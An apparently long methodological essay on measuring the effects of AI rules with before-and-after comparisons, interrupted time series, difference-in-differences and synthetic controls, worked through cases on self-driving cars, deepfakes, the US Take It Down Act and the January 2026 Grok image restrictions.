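Another difficulty was that the terrible figures for 1955 had probably caused the crackdown. Campbell points out that in any fluctuating series, even one of pure noise, the point after the "highest so far" will be lower on average. This is regression to the mean. An extreme value is usually due partly to chance, and there is no reason to expect the same luck next time. If recorded AI incidents fluctuate around a stable 40 a month and a government acts after a month with 52, the best guess for the following month is still 40.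 Anyone who simply compared the two months would credit the rule with a 23% reduction.

Campbell and Ross then compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island. Deaths per head fell in all five states in 1956. Rhode Island had a similar jump in 1955 and no crackdown, yet its death rate fell even more than Connecticut's. Ribicoff's claim looks very weak if judged on 1956 alone.

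The data from later years support his claim better. From 1957 to 1959, deaths fell steadily in Connecticut and rose steadily in Rhode Island, and the gap between Connecticut and the four other states combined kept widening. Regression to the mean can explain a fall from a peak, but it doesn't explain three more years of relative improvement well. The comparison may understate the effect if drivers from neighbouring states also slowed down.

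The monthly data are less clear. Glass's *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment* found that deaths per mile driven fell sharply between December 1955 and January 1956, just as the crackdown began. But they fell from December to January in six of the eight winters he examined, and the drop two years later was almost as large. After he removed the seasonal pattern, Connecticut's own series was inconclusive. Relative to the other four states, its death rate fell by 0.41 per 100 million miles, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance 6.5% of the time. More than half of that difference came from a rise in the other states. Glass did not correct for regression to the mean and wrote that he did not know how to.

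Campbell and Ross concluded that there was no unequivocal proof that the crackdown had reduced deaths. A year later, based mainly on the trend from 1957 to 1959, Campbell was willing to say that it had had some effect. That seems a fair reading, though even this limited conclusion required four years of data and four comparison states.

The same error can affect evaluations of AI rules, because governments often act after a scandal. The US federal reporting requirement of October 2026, for example, followed Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications. Linden notes that supporters of interrupted time series say the design controls for regression to the mean. This is reasonable when many ordinary months determine the trend. But in a short series that ends with a spike, the spike tilts the fitted line upwards, so the projection is too high and the rule looks more effective than it was.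 A simple check is to refit the trend without the months that prompted the rule.

Campbell advised officials to wait a year or two after an extreme before starting a reform if they wanted an honest answer. He recommended that those who needed a success, whether or not the reform worked, choose the very worst year and the very worst place.

### Thirty-nine before-and-after tests on AI incidents

Abraham and colleagues tested whether AI incidents changed after 17 events involving self-driving cars and 22 policies on deepfakes. For each, they compared the average of an adjusted incident series before and after the date and expressed the difference in standard deviations. They corrected the p-values for the number of tests, but did not project the earlier trend or use a control series.

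The events for self-driving cars were three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. None of the changes between the six months before an event and the six months after it was statistically significant. The directions also looked close to random. Of the eight events that the researchers expected to reduce incidents, three preceded a fall and four a rise. Uber's fatal crash and its suspension of testing both happened in March 2018, so a monthly comparison cannot separate them and gives the same result for each, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations. Press coverage makes even the sign of the result misleading for Cruise's suspension in 2023.

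These tests had almost no chance of detecting an effect. The database contains 75 self-driving incidents over 128 months, or three to four in a typical six-month window. Even a drop from four incidents before an event to none after it would be weak evidence of an effect, because all four would fall on the same side of the date one time in eight if the event made no difference.

For deepfakes, the researchers used the three months before and after each policy. They also grouped the policies into four "waves" and compared the six months before and after each wave. A positive change means there were more incidents than their model predicted.

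| Policy or wave | Date | Change in standard deviations | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge | December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| TikTok's policy update | August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |
| Wave 1: early laws and platform bans | January 2020 | +1.00 | 0.007 |
| Wave 2: technical standards and the proposed AI Act | January 2022 | +1.12 | 0.007 |
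| Wave 3: international declarations and a US executive order | October 2023 | +0.26 | 0.377 |
| Wave 4: labelling by platforms | March 2024 | −0.16 | 0.378 |

The TikTok result is based on very few incidents. In 2020 the database was recording a deepfake incident only every three to five months, so the six months around the policy update would normally contain one or two. Facebook's contest to build better deepfake detectors was followed by a jump of 1.77, almost the same size as the drop of 1.78 after TikTok's update. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest led people to discover more deepfakes, which is possible. But if a contest can precede a jump of that size without having caused more harm, a similar drop is weak evidence that TikTok's policy worked.

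The figures also don't show that the AI Act failed. None of its obligations applied when it entered into force in August 2024, and the first prohibitions took effect six months later. A test around August 2024 could at most detect companies preparing in advance.

A rising trend can also hide a successful rule. If incidents grow by 3% a month, as in the invented example, the average for the six months after any date is 19% higher than for the six months before. A rule that immediately cut incidents by 16% would leave the two averages about equal, and an analyst comparing them would conclude that the rule had no effect. If the cut were smaller, the second average would be higher and the rule would appear to have increased incidents.

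Something like this probably explains the first two waves. Abraham and colleagues themselves say that the increases are consistent with an upward trend already under way. They date a lasting rise in deepfake incidents to March 2022, two months after Wave 2 began. They removed a single smooth trend from the data, but they fitted it to the whole period from 2017 to 2025. Such a trend may absorb part of a policy's effect and does not show where incidents were heading just before each policy.

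The researchers describe the deepfake results as evidence about timing, since the policies were not randomly assigned and other events may fall in the same months. They also note that the database under-represents early deepfakes and that their series gives a demonstration video the same weight as a multimillion-dollar fraud. But elsewhere they write that early intervention by platforms "did work" and that broad international governance has failed. Their tests cannot support either claim without a projection from the months before each policy and a control series, perhaps from platforms that had not changed their rules.

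## Adding series that the rule did not touch

A control series can look different from the treated series as long as the same outside disturbances affect both and the rule does not affect the control. An analyst who chooses a control because it looks similar can misestimate the rule's effect.

From 2010, authorities in the Birmingham and Black Country region of England dimmed streetlights or turned them off for part of the night to save money. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2018), in *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies*, looked at night-time casualties on the region's minor roads, which fell below their earlier trend. But daytime casualties on the same roads fell too, and when the researchers used those as the control, they found no effect of the lighting change. When they instead used night-time casualties in another region, the closest match on population, roads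 and unemployment, reduced lighting again appeared to lower casualties. Changes to Birmingham's road layouts or to the way its police recorded accidents could explain the different results, because they would have affected casualties there by day and by night but not in the other region.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues therefore advise analysts to list the likely disturbances before choosing the control. They also advise planning the analysis both with and without the control, and giving the two results equal prominence. If an effect appears only when the control is included, something that happened to the control may have caused it.

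### Three designs

The three main designs use a control in different ways. In the formulas below, Y is the natural logarithm of the treated count and C is the natural logarithm of the control count, so a constant gap between Y and C means a constant ratio between the counts. Raising e to the power of the effect gives the rate ratio.

Difference-in-differences compares the two changes:

effect = (Y_after − Y_before) − (C_after − C_before)

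It assumes that the gap between the series would have stayed constant without the rule, which economists call parallel trends.

A controlled interrupted time series compares each series with its own projection:

effect in month t = (Y_t − projected Y_t) − (C_t − projected C_t)

The two series may have different trends. The design assumes that, without the rule, both trends would have continued and any later disturbance would have shifted both series from their trends by the same percentage.

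A synthetic control replaces the single control with a weighted average of several untreated series, called donors:

effect in month t = Y_t − (w_1·C_1t + w_2·C_2t + … + w_n·C_nt)

The weights w are zero or positive and add up to 1. The analyst chooses them to minimize the squared gaps between the treated series and the weighted average before the rule, and assumes that the same weights would have kept those gaps small afterwards if there had been no rule.

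In the invented example, the treated series was on trend to reach 57 incidents a month but reached 48, a rate ratio of 0.84. Suppose a control series, which the rule does not cover, ends the year 10% above its own trend, perhaps because of a new model. A controlled interrupted time series assumes that the same cause would have raised the treated series by 10% too, to 62.7. The rate ratio is then 48/62.7, or 0.77, and the apparent reduction grows from 16% to 23%.

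The control series also adds uncertainty. Using the trend alone, the expected range of 44 to 74 incidents gives a rate ratio between 0.65 and 1.09. If the control is about as large and as noisy as the treated series, and the random errors in the two series are unrelated, the range widens to 0.53 to 1.11. Even with a control ten times as large, the upper end would be about 1. The control may have removed a bias, but the data are still compatible with the rule having no effect.

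The two designs give different results when the series were growing at different rates before the rule. Suppose the control had been growing by 2% a month and the treated series by 3%. The control's trend alone would have raised it by 27% over the year, and it finished 10% above that trend, so it grew by almost 40%. Difference-in-differences applies the same growth to the treated series, which gives 56 expected incidents and a rate ratio of 0.86. The controlled interrupted time series still gives 0.77. If both series had been growing by 3% a month, the two designs would have given the same ratio.

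Supporters of difference-in-differences and of controlled interrupted time series have argued about which design is stronger. In *Do Birds of a Methodological Feather Flock Together?*, Fry and Hatfield (2020) proved that difference-in-differences with a separate trend for each group produces the same counterfactual as a controlled interrupted time series that leaves the path after the intervention free. Simpler versions of the two designs can give very different estimates. One study they re-analysed had asked whether expanding Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, reduced re-arrests among people leaving county jails. Re-arrests had followed different trends in the treated and control counties before the expansion. Methods that allowed for this found that re-arrests fell by about two percentage points at first and by slightly more each month. Plain difference-in-differences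 gave an effect 84% smaller halfway through the period after the expansion.

In another re-analysis, of prescriptions for the overdose-reversal drug naloxone, the groups had matched closely before the Medicaid expansion and then diverged along a curve. Because the controlled interrupted time series fitted a straight line on each side of the expansion, it estimated an initial drop of 67 prescriptions, far from what the other three methods gave. Fry and Hatfield recommend the flexible versions unless there is a good reason to restrict them.

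The gap between two series can also be constant on one scale but not on another. Fry and Hatfield simulated two series, (t/2)² and (t/3)², that no intervention had affected. The difference between them keeps widening, so difference-in-differences on the raw numbers finds an effect that doesn't exist. But the first series is always 2.25 times the second, so the gap between their logarithms is constant and the same design applied to logarithms finds no effect. AI incident counts have often grown by a percentage rather than by a fixed amount, so logarithms are usually the safer choice.

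### Letting the data choose the control

A synthetic control seems to spare the analyst from choosing a comparison. The analyst can also check whether a gap could be due to chance, by treating each donor in turn as if it were the treated series and counting how often a gap as large appears. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), a study of the US Take It Down Act, did this with 32 other sections of a web forum as donors. With 32 donors, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 33, or 0.03. With nine donors it would be 0.10, so no effect, however large, could be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

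Because the weights add up to 1, the average cannot grow faster than its fastest-growing donor, so an AI harm that is spreading faster than every donor has no good match. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) deals with this by widening the confidence interval to allow for a steady drift between the treated series and the donors, up to a limit that the analyst sets.

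A close match before the rule is not enough either. *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* (2019), a study of a Missouri handgun law, points out that such a match offers little reassurance if later shocks differ in kind from earlier ones, as a more severe recession might. Control series that followed a deepfake series closely while image generators were improving might stop following it when video generators arrive.

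Matching on past data can also produce an unstable choice of control. Calvert and Erickson (2021), in *Recreational cannabis legalization and alcohol purchasing*, picked a control for each of three US states that had legalised cannabis, mainly by how closely the two states' alcohol purchases had moved together beforehand. New Jersey matched Colorado best, and Texas matched Washington. When they kept only households with data from both before and after legalisation, the best matches became North Carolina and Illinois, although nothing about the states had changed. The choice hardly mattered for Oregon's purchases of spirits, where the estimated fall was 13% against the matched state and 15% against all states that had not legalised. Agreement between different controls is more convincing than a close fit with one state.

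### England and Scotland after the 2012 health act

The Health and Social Care Act of 2012 gave groups led by family doctors control of about two-thirds of the health service budget in England. Many experts expected the doctors to send fewer patients to specialists. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* (Lopez Bernal, Lu and colleagues, 2017) uses Scotland as the control. The other three nations of the UK were the obvious candidates because they shared England's population trends and type of health system but not the act. Northern Ireland had no equivalent data, and the Welsh data were less stable than Scotland's before the reform. The researchers also removed some kinds of visit from the English figures because the Scottish figures did not include them.

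By the end of 2015, specialist visits in England were 12.7% above England's earlier trend. With Scotland as the control, the excess was 15.9%. The difference came from a slight slowdown in Scotland that was not statistically significant. Using Scotland also nearly doubled the width of the confidence interval for the change in quarterly growth, which went from 0.7–1.5% to 0.6–2.1%. Using Wales made the estimated increase larger still, partly because the Welsh trend had fallen for unrelated reasons.

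The conclusion that visits rose holds whichever control is used, but the estimated size of the rise changes. The best single estimate is probably 12.7%, since the additional three points come from a change in Scotland that may be noise. The control was most useful for making a UK-wide cause unlikely, but it could not rule out another cause found only in England. The researchers searched for other national policies and found one, but it began a year later and targeted emergency admissions, which had not changed.

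### A simulation of four ways to use a control

Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, tested the statistical options on invented data, where they knew the true effect. They based the data on a Scottish pilot in which police officers carried naloxone, with Glasgow as the treated area and Edinburgh as the control. Each dataset contained a sudden effect in the treated series and, at the same moment, a disturbance that hit both series equally. They compared four methods:

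- a controlled interrupted time series, with a different trend for each area
- difference-in-differences, with no difference in trend
- a single interrupted time series fitted to the difference between the two areas
- an interrupted time series for the treated area, with the control as an explanatory variable

The 12 scenarios combined parallel or diverging trends, independent or autocorrelated errors, and three patterns of noise. The series had between 24 and 312 time points, and the researchers generated 300 datasets for each length.

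Using the control as an explanatory variable gave estimates that were off by about half the true effect, even in the easiest scenario, with parallel trends and little noise. Using no control gave roughly the same error. The other three methods were off by at most 3.5%. Difference-in-differences became inaccurate when the trends diverged. In an additional test where the control's trend rose and fell irregularly, the standard controlled interrupted time series was also off by more than half the true effect.

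The most robust method modeled the difference between the series and added splines, smooth curves that let the difference bend over time. Even with the irregular trend, its estimate was off by only 0.6% when the series had 312 time points. But in that test it needed more than 56 points for a low bias, and 56 monthly points span nearly five years. With strong autocorrelation, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 81% to 87% of the time.

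The study used continuous outcomes, a single control and sudden effects only. A flexible curve could absorb much of a gradual effect, which matters for rules that companies adopt slowly. For small monthly counts, the study's most useful result may be its finding against using the control as an explanatory variable, since published studies still do this.

Manca and colleagues also checked how often a standard test detected trends that were already diverging before the intervention. With little noise, the test detected the divergence in 80% of the shortest series and 95% of the longest. With more noise, it did so in about 25% of the shortest and 65% to 68% of the longest. The shortest series had 12 points on each side of the intervention, which is as many points as a monthly series would have one year after a rule took effect.

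### Why passing a trend test is weak reassurance

Researchers often test whether the treated and control series were moving in parallel before a rule, and go ahead if they find no significant difference. In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth examined this practice in 12 papers from leading economics journals. For each paper, he calculated how large a difference in trends the usual test would detect 80% of the time. In several papers, a difference of that size would have biased the estimate by about as much as the effect the paper reported. With a difference that the test would detect half the time, the 95% confidence interval in the worst case contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

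Passing the test can make the bias worse. Researchers usually compare each month with the last month before the rule. If the treated series is rising relative to the control, the test is most likely to miss the rise when that reference month happens to be low. The low month also exaggerates the increase after the rule. In Roth's calculations, the bias in the first period after treatment was up to twice as large among datasets that passed.

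Roth adds that a gap that grows exponentially is especially hard to detect because it is small before the rule and large after it. For example, a gap that doubles every six months might widen from one incident to four in the year before a rule and from four to 16 in the year after. A test could easily miss the growth before the rule, and an analyst could mistake the later growth for an effect of the rule.

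Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, propose replacing the pass-or-fail test with a limit on how wrong the assumption could be. They split the estimated difference in each period into the true effect and a bias, δ, which is the difference in trends that would have existed anyway. One version of their limit is:

|δ_(t+1) − δ_t| ≤ M̄ × (the largest such change between neighbouring periods before the rule)

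With M̄ at 0, the trends after the rule are exactly parallel. With M̄ at 1, the gap may shift in any month after the rule by as much as it did in its worst month before. Another version suits slow drifts and limits how quickly the gap's slope can change:

|(δ_(t+1) − δ_t) − (δ_t − δ_(t−1))| ≤ M

Here M = 0 means that the gap continues along a straight line. In either version, the analyst can raise the limit until the range of possible effects includes zero, and report the limit at which that happens.

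Suppose that in the invented example both series had been growing by 3% a month, so that difference-in-differences also gives 0.77, and that the gap between them had never shifted by more than 2% in a month. With M̄ at 1, twelve such shifts in the same direction could add up to about 24%. The true rate ratio could then be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.97, and at an M̄ of about 1.1 the range would include 1, meaning no effect. These ranges do not allow for random error. A count of 40 typically varies by 16% through chance alone, so establishing a limit as low as 2% would take much more data than most AI incident series have.

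The breaking point can be low. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and Reddit, found a significant effect on daily comments that held only up to an M̄ of 0.30. The effect on the number of people commenting held up to 0.50. Both results therefore hold only if the trends stayed considerably closer to parallel afterwards than they had been at their worst before.

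### Other jurisdictions

For an AI rule, the most obvious control is a place where the rule does not apply. It gets the same new models at about the same time, and the same international news stories may prompt people there to report incidents. If one database covers both places, changes in its staffing and search methods also affect both series.

The main danger is spillover, an effect of the rule on a series meant to be untouched. A company may find it cheaper to change its product everywhere than to maintain a separate European version. Suppose a rule cuts incidents by 20% in the EU, and the company's changes also cut them by 10% elsewhere. The comparison gives a rate ratio of 0.80/0.90, or 0.89, so the analyst reports an 11% reduction instead of 20%. If the company makes the full change worldwide, the estimated effect is zero, even though the rule has prevented more harm than it would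 have if only the EU product had changed.

Other governments also make rules, which limits their use as controls. The United States might have served as a control for the EU's reporting duty of August 2025, but California's SB 53 took effect five months later. New York and Illinois can still serve as controls for California until their own laws begin in 2027, but only for products that differ between states, and few frontier models do.

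Location works better when a company releases a product country by country. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared countries where a petition website offered its AI tool with countries where it did not. Some countries did not meet the requirements for difference-in-differences, so the researchers also ran a synthetic control that could include them, and the results agreed. A release rule that makes a company withdraw a feature in one country but not others would allow a similar comparison. An analyst should first check the company's release notes for changes it made everywhere.

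### Harms that the rule does not cover

Data on a second kind of harm in the same place can reveal local changes that data from other countries would not show. Lopez Bernal and colleagues describe a study of compulsory cycle helmets in New South Wales that used limb injuries as the control for head injuries. If the law had simply discouraged cycling, both would have fallen. A study of suicides during Spain's financial crisis used accidental deaths as the control because both kinds of death go through similar judicial review and recording, so a change in the recording process would have affected both.

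For a rule against sexual deepfakes, deepfake fraud could serve as the control series. Both depend on image and video generators, and both enter the databases mainly through the press. But new safeguards on an image generator might also reduce fraud, which would hide part of the rule's effect. People or tools might also move from sexual deepfakes to fraud, which would raise the control series and make the rule look more successful than it was. The same distortion could occur if journalists covered fraud more once sexual deepfakes were no longer news.

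The two harms must also react alike to outside events, which excludes many pairs. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Arizona, but nobody can suspend the anonymous users of deepfake software. Abraham and colleagues give this as part of the reason that the self-driving car and deepfake series followed different paths. Crashes of self-driving cars would therefore be a poor control for deepfakes, even if both series had been growing at the same rate.

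### Firms and models below a threshold

Many AI rules, including SB 53 and the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models, apply only above a threshold. The smaller firms and less capable models below it operate in the same country, with the same press coverage and largely the same other laws, so comparing them with those above it avoids many of the differences between countries.

But the threshold makes the groups differ, because it picks out the most capable models. The comparison is still acceptable if each group has a stable trend of its own and later disturbances affect both equally. It fails if a breakthrough reaches only the largest developers. Legislators may also have singled out a group because its incidents had just risen, a problem that Lopez Bernal and colleagues raise about a smoking ban aimed at secondary school pupils. The treated series may then fall back while the control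 does not, even if the rule had no effect, as Connecticut's road deaths may have done after 1955.

Users can switch too. If a large company blocks a harmful request, some people will try a smaller company's model or download one. This adds harms to the control series and exaggerates the rule's effect on total harm. Models also cross the threshold as they improve, which removes the most capable systems from the control group. An analyst should therefore fix each firm's group at the start date. Even then, press reports often don't identify the model involved in an incident, so the analyst can't assign that incident to either group.

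### Similar harms without AI

Ordinary fraud could be a control for AI-assisted fraud, and conventional car crashes could be a control for self-driving car crashes. These conventional series often have many more cases than any AI series, so they add little random error. They also share many disturbances with the AI series. Weather and traffic affect both kinds of car, and an economic downturn or a new police reporting system could affect both kinds of fraud. Because the rule does not apply to conventional harms, spillover is less likely than it would be between two versions of the same AI product.

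But a new AI model may raise AI-assisted fraud without affecting conventional fraud, and this is the disturbance that studies of AI rules most need to control for. The two series may even move in opposite directions if criminals switch from ordinary phone scams to ones that use cloned voices. The resulting fall in conventional fraud would lower the counterfactual and make an effective rule look weak. Victims and police may also be unable to tell whether a scammer used AI, so the way they classify cases can change as awareness grows.

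### Combining controls

An analyst can use two kinds of control at once. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) describes a triple-difference design that adds a second comparison to the first. For a European ban on sexual deepfakes, it could be:

effect = (change in sexual deepfakes − change in deepfake fraud, in the EU) − (the same difference elsewhere)

This removes the effects of events that affect all deepfakes in Europe, such as a new European database, and of events that affect sexual deepfakes everywhere, such as a celebrity scandal. It doesn't help if a company withdraws its image tool worldwide. It also combines the random errors of four series.

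Adding more controls of the same kind may help little. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) notes that controls exposed to the same event share the resulting error. Ten countries that all received the same product change would give similar but wrong estimates. Controls whose likely errors run in opposite directions are more useful. Comparisons with other countries tend to understate a rule's effect because companies extend their changes abroad, while comparisons with uncovered harms tend to overstate it if people switch to those harms. In the invented example, if a new model caused the control's 10% rise, the rise supports the estimate of 0.77. If the rise came from people switching to a harm that the rule does not cover, the earlier 0.84 is closer to the truth.

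## Two tests on sexual deepfakes: the Take It Down Act and the Grok restrictions

The US Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them on request. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, seems to be the only study that estimates the law's effect with a control. They found more deepfake activity after the vote in Congress than their synthetic controls predicted.

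The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. President Trump had already indicated that he would sign it, so the researchers treat that day as the start of the rule. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, shut down and said that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. Nobody has confirmed that the vote led to the closure. Because the two events were a week apart, the researchers count them as one intervention.

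### Three forums and seven comparisons

The study covers three forums that stayed open. The researchers withhold the names of two to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a large forum for sexual images and videos, with a section for deepfakes of adults who are reasonably well known. On Website B, users upload material under tags, including "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". The third is 4chan, where posters are anonymous. Its Adult Requests board lets users ask others to find or make sexual images. The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads there and classed 86% as requests for deepfakes.

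They counted posts for 48 weeks, 25 before the vote and 23 after it. On Websites A and B, they also counted newly active contributors, people who had not posted in the previous two months. They built each synthetic control from other pornographic sections of the same forum.

| Series | Average weekly gap after the vote | Rank in the placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests: posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
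| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes: new contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": new contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

Website A's deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole study, so a gap of 737 is about half that. The gap is about a third of the average volume on the 4chan board and a ninth for Website B's AI tag.

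The ranks come from a placebo test, which treats each comparison section in turn as if it were the law's target. For each section, the researchers divided the average squared gap after the vote by the average squared gap before it. A high ratio means the section followed its synthetic control closely before the vote and then moved away from it. The p-value is the section's rank on this ratio, divided by the number of sections in the test.

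After the researchers dropped comparison sections with sparse data or a poor match, only nine comparison boards were left for 4chan, so the lowest possible p-value there was 0.10. They mark the 4chan result as significant because it reached that minimum. This is too generous, because a board that the law had not affected would still rank first one time in ten.

The results are more convincing together. If deepfake sections behaved like any other section, and the three forums moved independently, the chance that deepfake sections would rank first for posts on all three would be below 1 in 4,000, even allowing for the three tags tried on Website B. Something unusual almost certainly happened to these sections. But because the test compares them with sections for cam performers or amateur photographs, it can't show whether the cause was a law, a closed website or a better image generator.

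### When the rise began

On Website A, posts began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, and the gap was obvious by mid-April, before the House had voted. The researchers therefore reran the analysis with the start date moved back to 16 March. The average gap hardly changed, from 737 to 763 posts a week, and they conclude that the result is robust.

The same check suggests that the break happened in March. The average squared gap was 79 times as large after the intervention as before it using the April date, and 635 times as large using the March date. The average gap afterwards was nearly the same for both dates, so most of the difference between the ratios must come from a closer match beforehand, when the six weeks of drift are excluded from the "before" period. The rise is real under either date, but it is hard to attribute to the vote if it began six weeks earlier.

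The Senate had passed the bill in February, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that some users may have followed its progress and changed websites early. This is possible, but it would mean that people reacted to a coming ban by posting more. They also point out that 16 March was the deadline for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content under the UK's Online Safety Act, and they accept that they cannot separate the effects of the two laws.

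The problem with the 4chan data is an outage from 14 to 25 April, which ended three days before the vote. Activity on the Adult Requests board and in its synthetic control then took until about 19 May to return to the earlier trend. The board had fewer posts than its synthetic control before the outage and more afterwards. A backlog of requests could explain a few busy weeks, but probably not a gap that averages 3,294 posts a week over five months. A change in which users came back after the outage is harder to rule out.

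On Website B, posts under the AI tag dipped slightly after the vote and did not rise sharply until mid-June. The three forums therefore departed from their controls at three different times, which the researchers attribute to differences in what users knew and how much enforcement they expected. Each forum's departure could also have had a separate cause.

Website B's tags may also be an imprecise measure of what the Act forbids. "AI-generated" covers anything made with AI tools, which may include pictures of invented people, whom the Act does not protect. "Fakes", the tag for pictures altered to look like someone else, is closer to what the law forbids, and it showed no significant change. The researchers also warn that users may have begun to avoid the "Fakes" and "Celebrities" tags. If so, some of the apparent growth in AI posts came from users tagging the same kind of material differently.

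### Users who moved from the closed site

The study counts activity on the forums MrDeepfakes users could have moved to, but not the activity that ended when MrDeepfakes closed. If 500 weekly posts had moved from the closed site to Website A, the study would show an increase of 500 while the total stayed the same.

Displacement of this kind has happened before. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research on two 2018 US laws against online sex trafficking. Two large sex advertising sites shut down, and within months advertisements and visits had increased on foreign sites outside the reach of US law.

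But MrDeepfakes may have been too small to account for the whole rise. The researchers cite an earlier count of 48,734 posts and 1,880 contributors on the site. That averages about 130 posts a week over its seven years, whereas weekly posts on Websites A and B together rose by about 840. The comparison is rough, because MrDeepfakes may have been much busier at the end and its visitors may have started posting only after they had to go elsewhere. The researchers believe there was growth as well as migration. The study doesn't include weekly figures for MrDeepfakes up to its closure, and these would help to settle the question.

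Some activity also moves to places where researchers cannot count it. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed 282,154 comments from a different 4chan board between June and November 2025. Many users knew about the Act but were not worried by it. One said he shared material in groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, because that "isn't technically covered in the law". Long-standing members wrote 8% of the posts but made a third of the references to Session. The researchers stopped collecting data in November because the community moved to another board, whose archive was much harder to copy. An analyst who kept counting posts on the old board would have recorded a steep fall in deepfakes.

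### Better tools in the same months

Improvements in AI could have widened the gap even if the law had no effect. Most of the comparison sections contain ordinary photographs and videos, so a better image or video generator would raise the deepfake series but not the synthetic control.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied the Adult Requests board for 41 days in early 2026. It estimated that 66.5% of the deepfake videos there were made with Wan, a video model that anyone can download. Wan can work from a single photograph of the victim, whereas an earlier technique needed about 20. The board's users shared a guide to cutting the time Wan 2.1 takes to make a clip on a home computer from 50 minutes to five. Alibaba released Wan 2.1 in late February 2025, about three weeks before posts on Website A began to climb.

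The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Wan caused the rise. Cui and colleagues collected their data a year later, so they can't tell when people began using Wan. A model available to everyone should also have affected 4chan and Website B in March. They do attribute a change in who is targeted to easier tools. People who are not celebrities made up 55.8% of targets on the board, compared with 4.7% in earlier research on other sites.

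Two more changes fell within the study period. Civitai, a website where people share image models, removed models of real people in May 2025. Medeiros and colleagues report that mentions of models and other tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, and suggest that users had moved there from Civitai. However, their data begin on 9 June, so June is incomplete and there is no baseline from before the removal. If Civitai removed the models because of the Act, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro imply, any resulting move to 4chan is part of the Act's effect, not a rival explanation.

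In August, Elon Musk's company xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to its chatbot Grok, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The launch came too late to explain the start of the rise on any of the forums. It could have widened the gap in the last weeks, or narrowed it by drawing people away from the forums.

Without an estimate of what the new tools did, even the direction of the law's effect is uncertain. If better tools alone would have brought Website A 1,000 extra posts a week, the actual increase of 737 would mean that the law and the closure had prevented 263 posts a week. If the tools would have brought only 300, the law and the closure would have added 437.

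AI-generated pornography of invented people might be a better control. It is made with the same models as deepfakes of real people but falls outside the Act. Medeiros and colleagues found a lot of it on Reddit, which complicated their analysis. The control would fail if the law led users to switch from real to invented people, or if moderators removed both kinds.

The study is good evidence that deepfake posting on these three forums did not collapse in the five months after the vote. Its stronger claims are less secure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that the Act's passage "caused a significant increase" on Website B, but they acknowledge that their design cannot isolate the effect of any single event. They also could not test the part of the law most likely to reduce the counts, the duty to remove images on request, because it began on 19 May 2026, more than seven months after their data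 end.

### What happened on X

The January 2026 limits on Grok are a release rule that the company set itself. Grok replies publicly from an account on X, the social network owned by the same company. In late December 2025, Grok gained a tool for editing any picture on X with one click. Users began replying to women's photographs with requests to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results under the originals.

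On 9 January, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January (15 January in Europe), it announced that it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X also said it would block users from generating pictures of real people in underwear or swimwear, in countries where such images are illegal.

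*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images that the account posted between 25 December and 1 January. An AI model labelled 53% of them as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. When AI Forensics, the non-profit behind the study, checked again on 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%.

Other estimates for the same weeks show how much the sexualised share depends on the definition used. The New York Times, in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), put it at no less than 41% of 4.4 million images over nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives 65% of 4.6 million images over 11 days, but its definition includes swimwear and suggestive poses, and the researchers did not assess consent. An analyst who took the "before" figure from one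 of these sources and the "after" figure from the other could mistake this 24-point difference for a change in the share.

### How much of the fall the limits explain

AI Forensics used the same description, "minimal attire", for both of its figures, and the difference between them is too large to be due to chance. The 20,000 December images came from about 8,500 users. Even if each user counted as only one observation, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. A few hundred images in January would have been enough to confirm a fall of this size.

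The speed of the fall is also evidence that the restrictions worked. Campbell warned that a before-and-after design detects only abrupt changes, and this one was abrupt, with the share falling by at least four-fifths in under two weeks. Slow changes in AI or in public attitudes would not cause so fast a fall.

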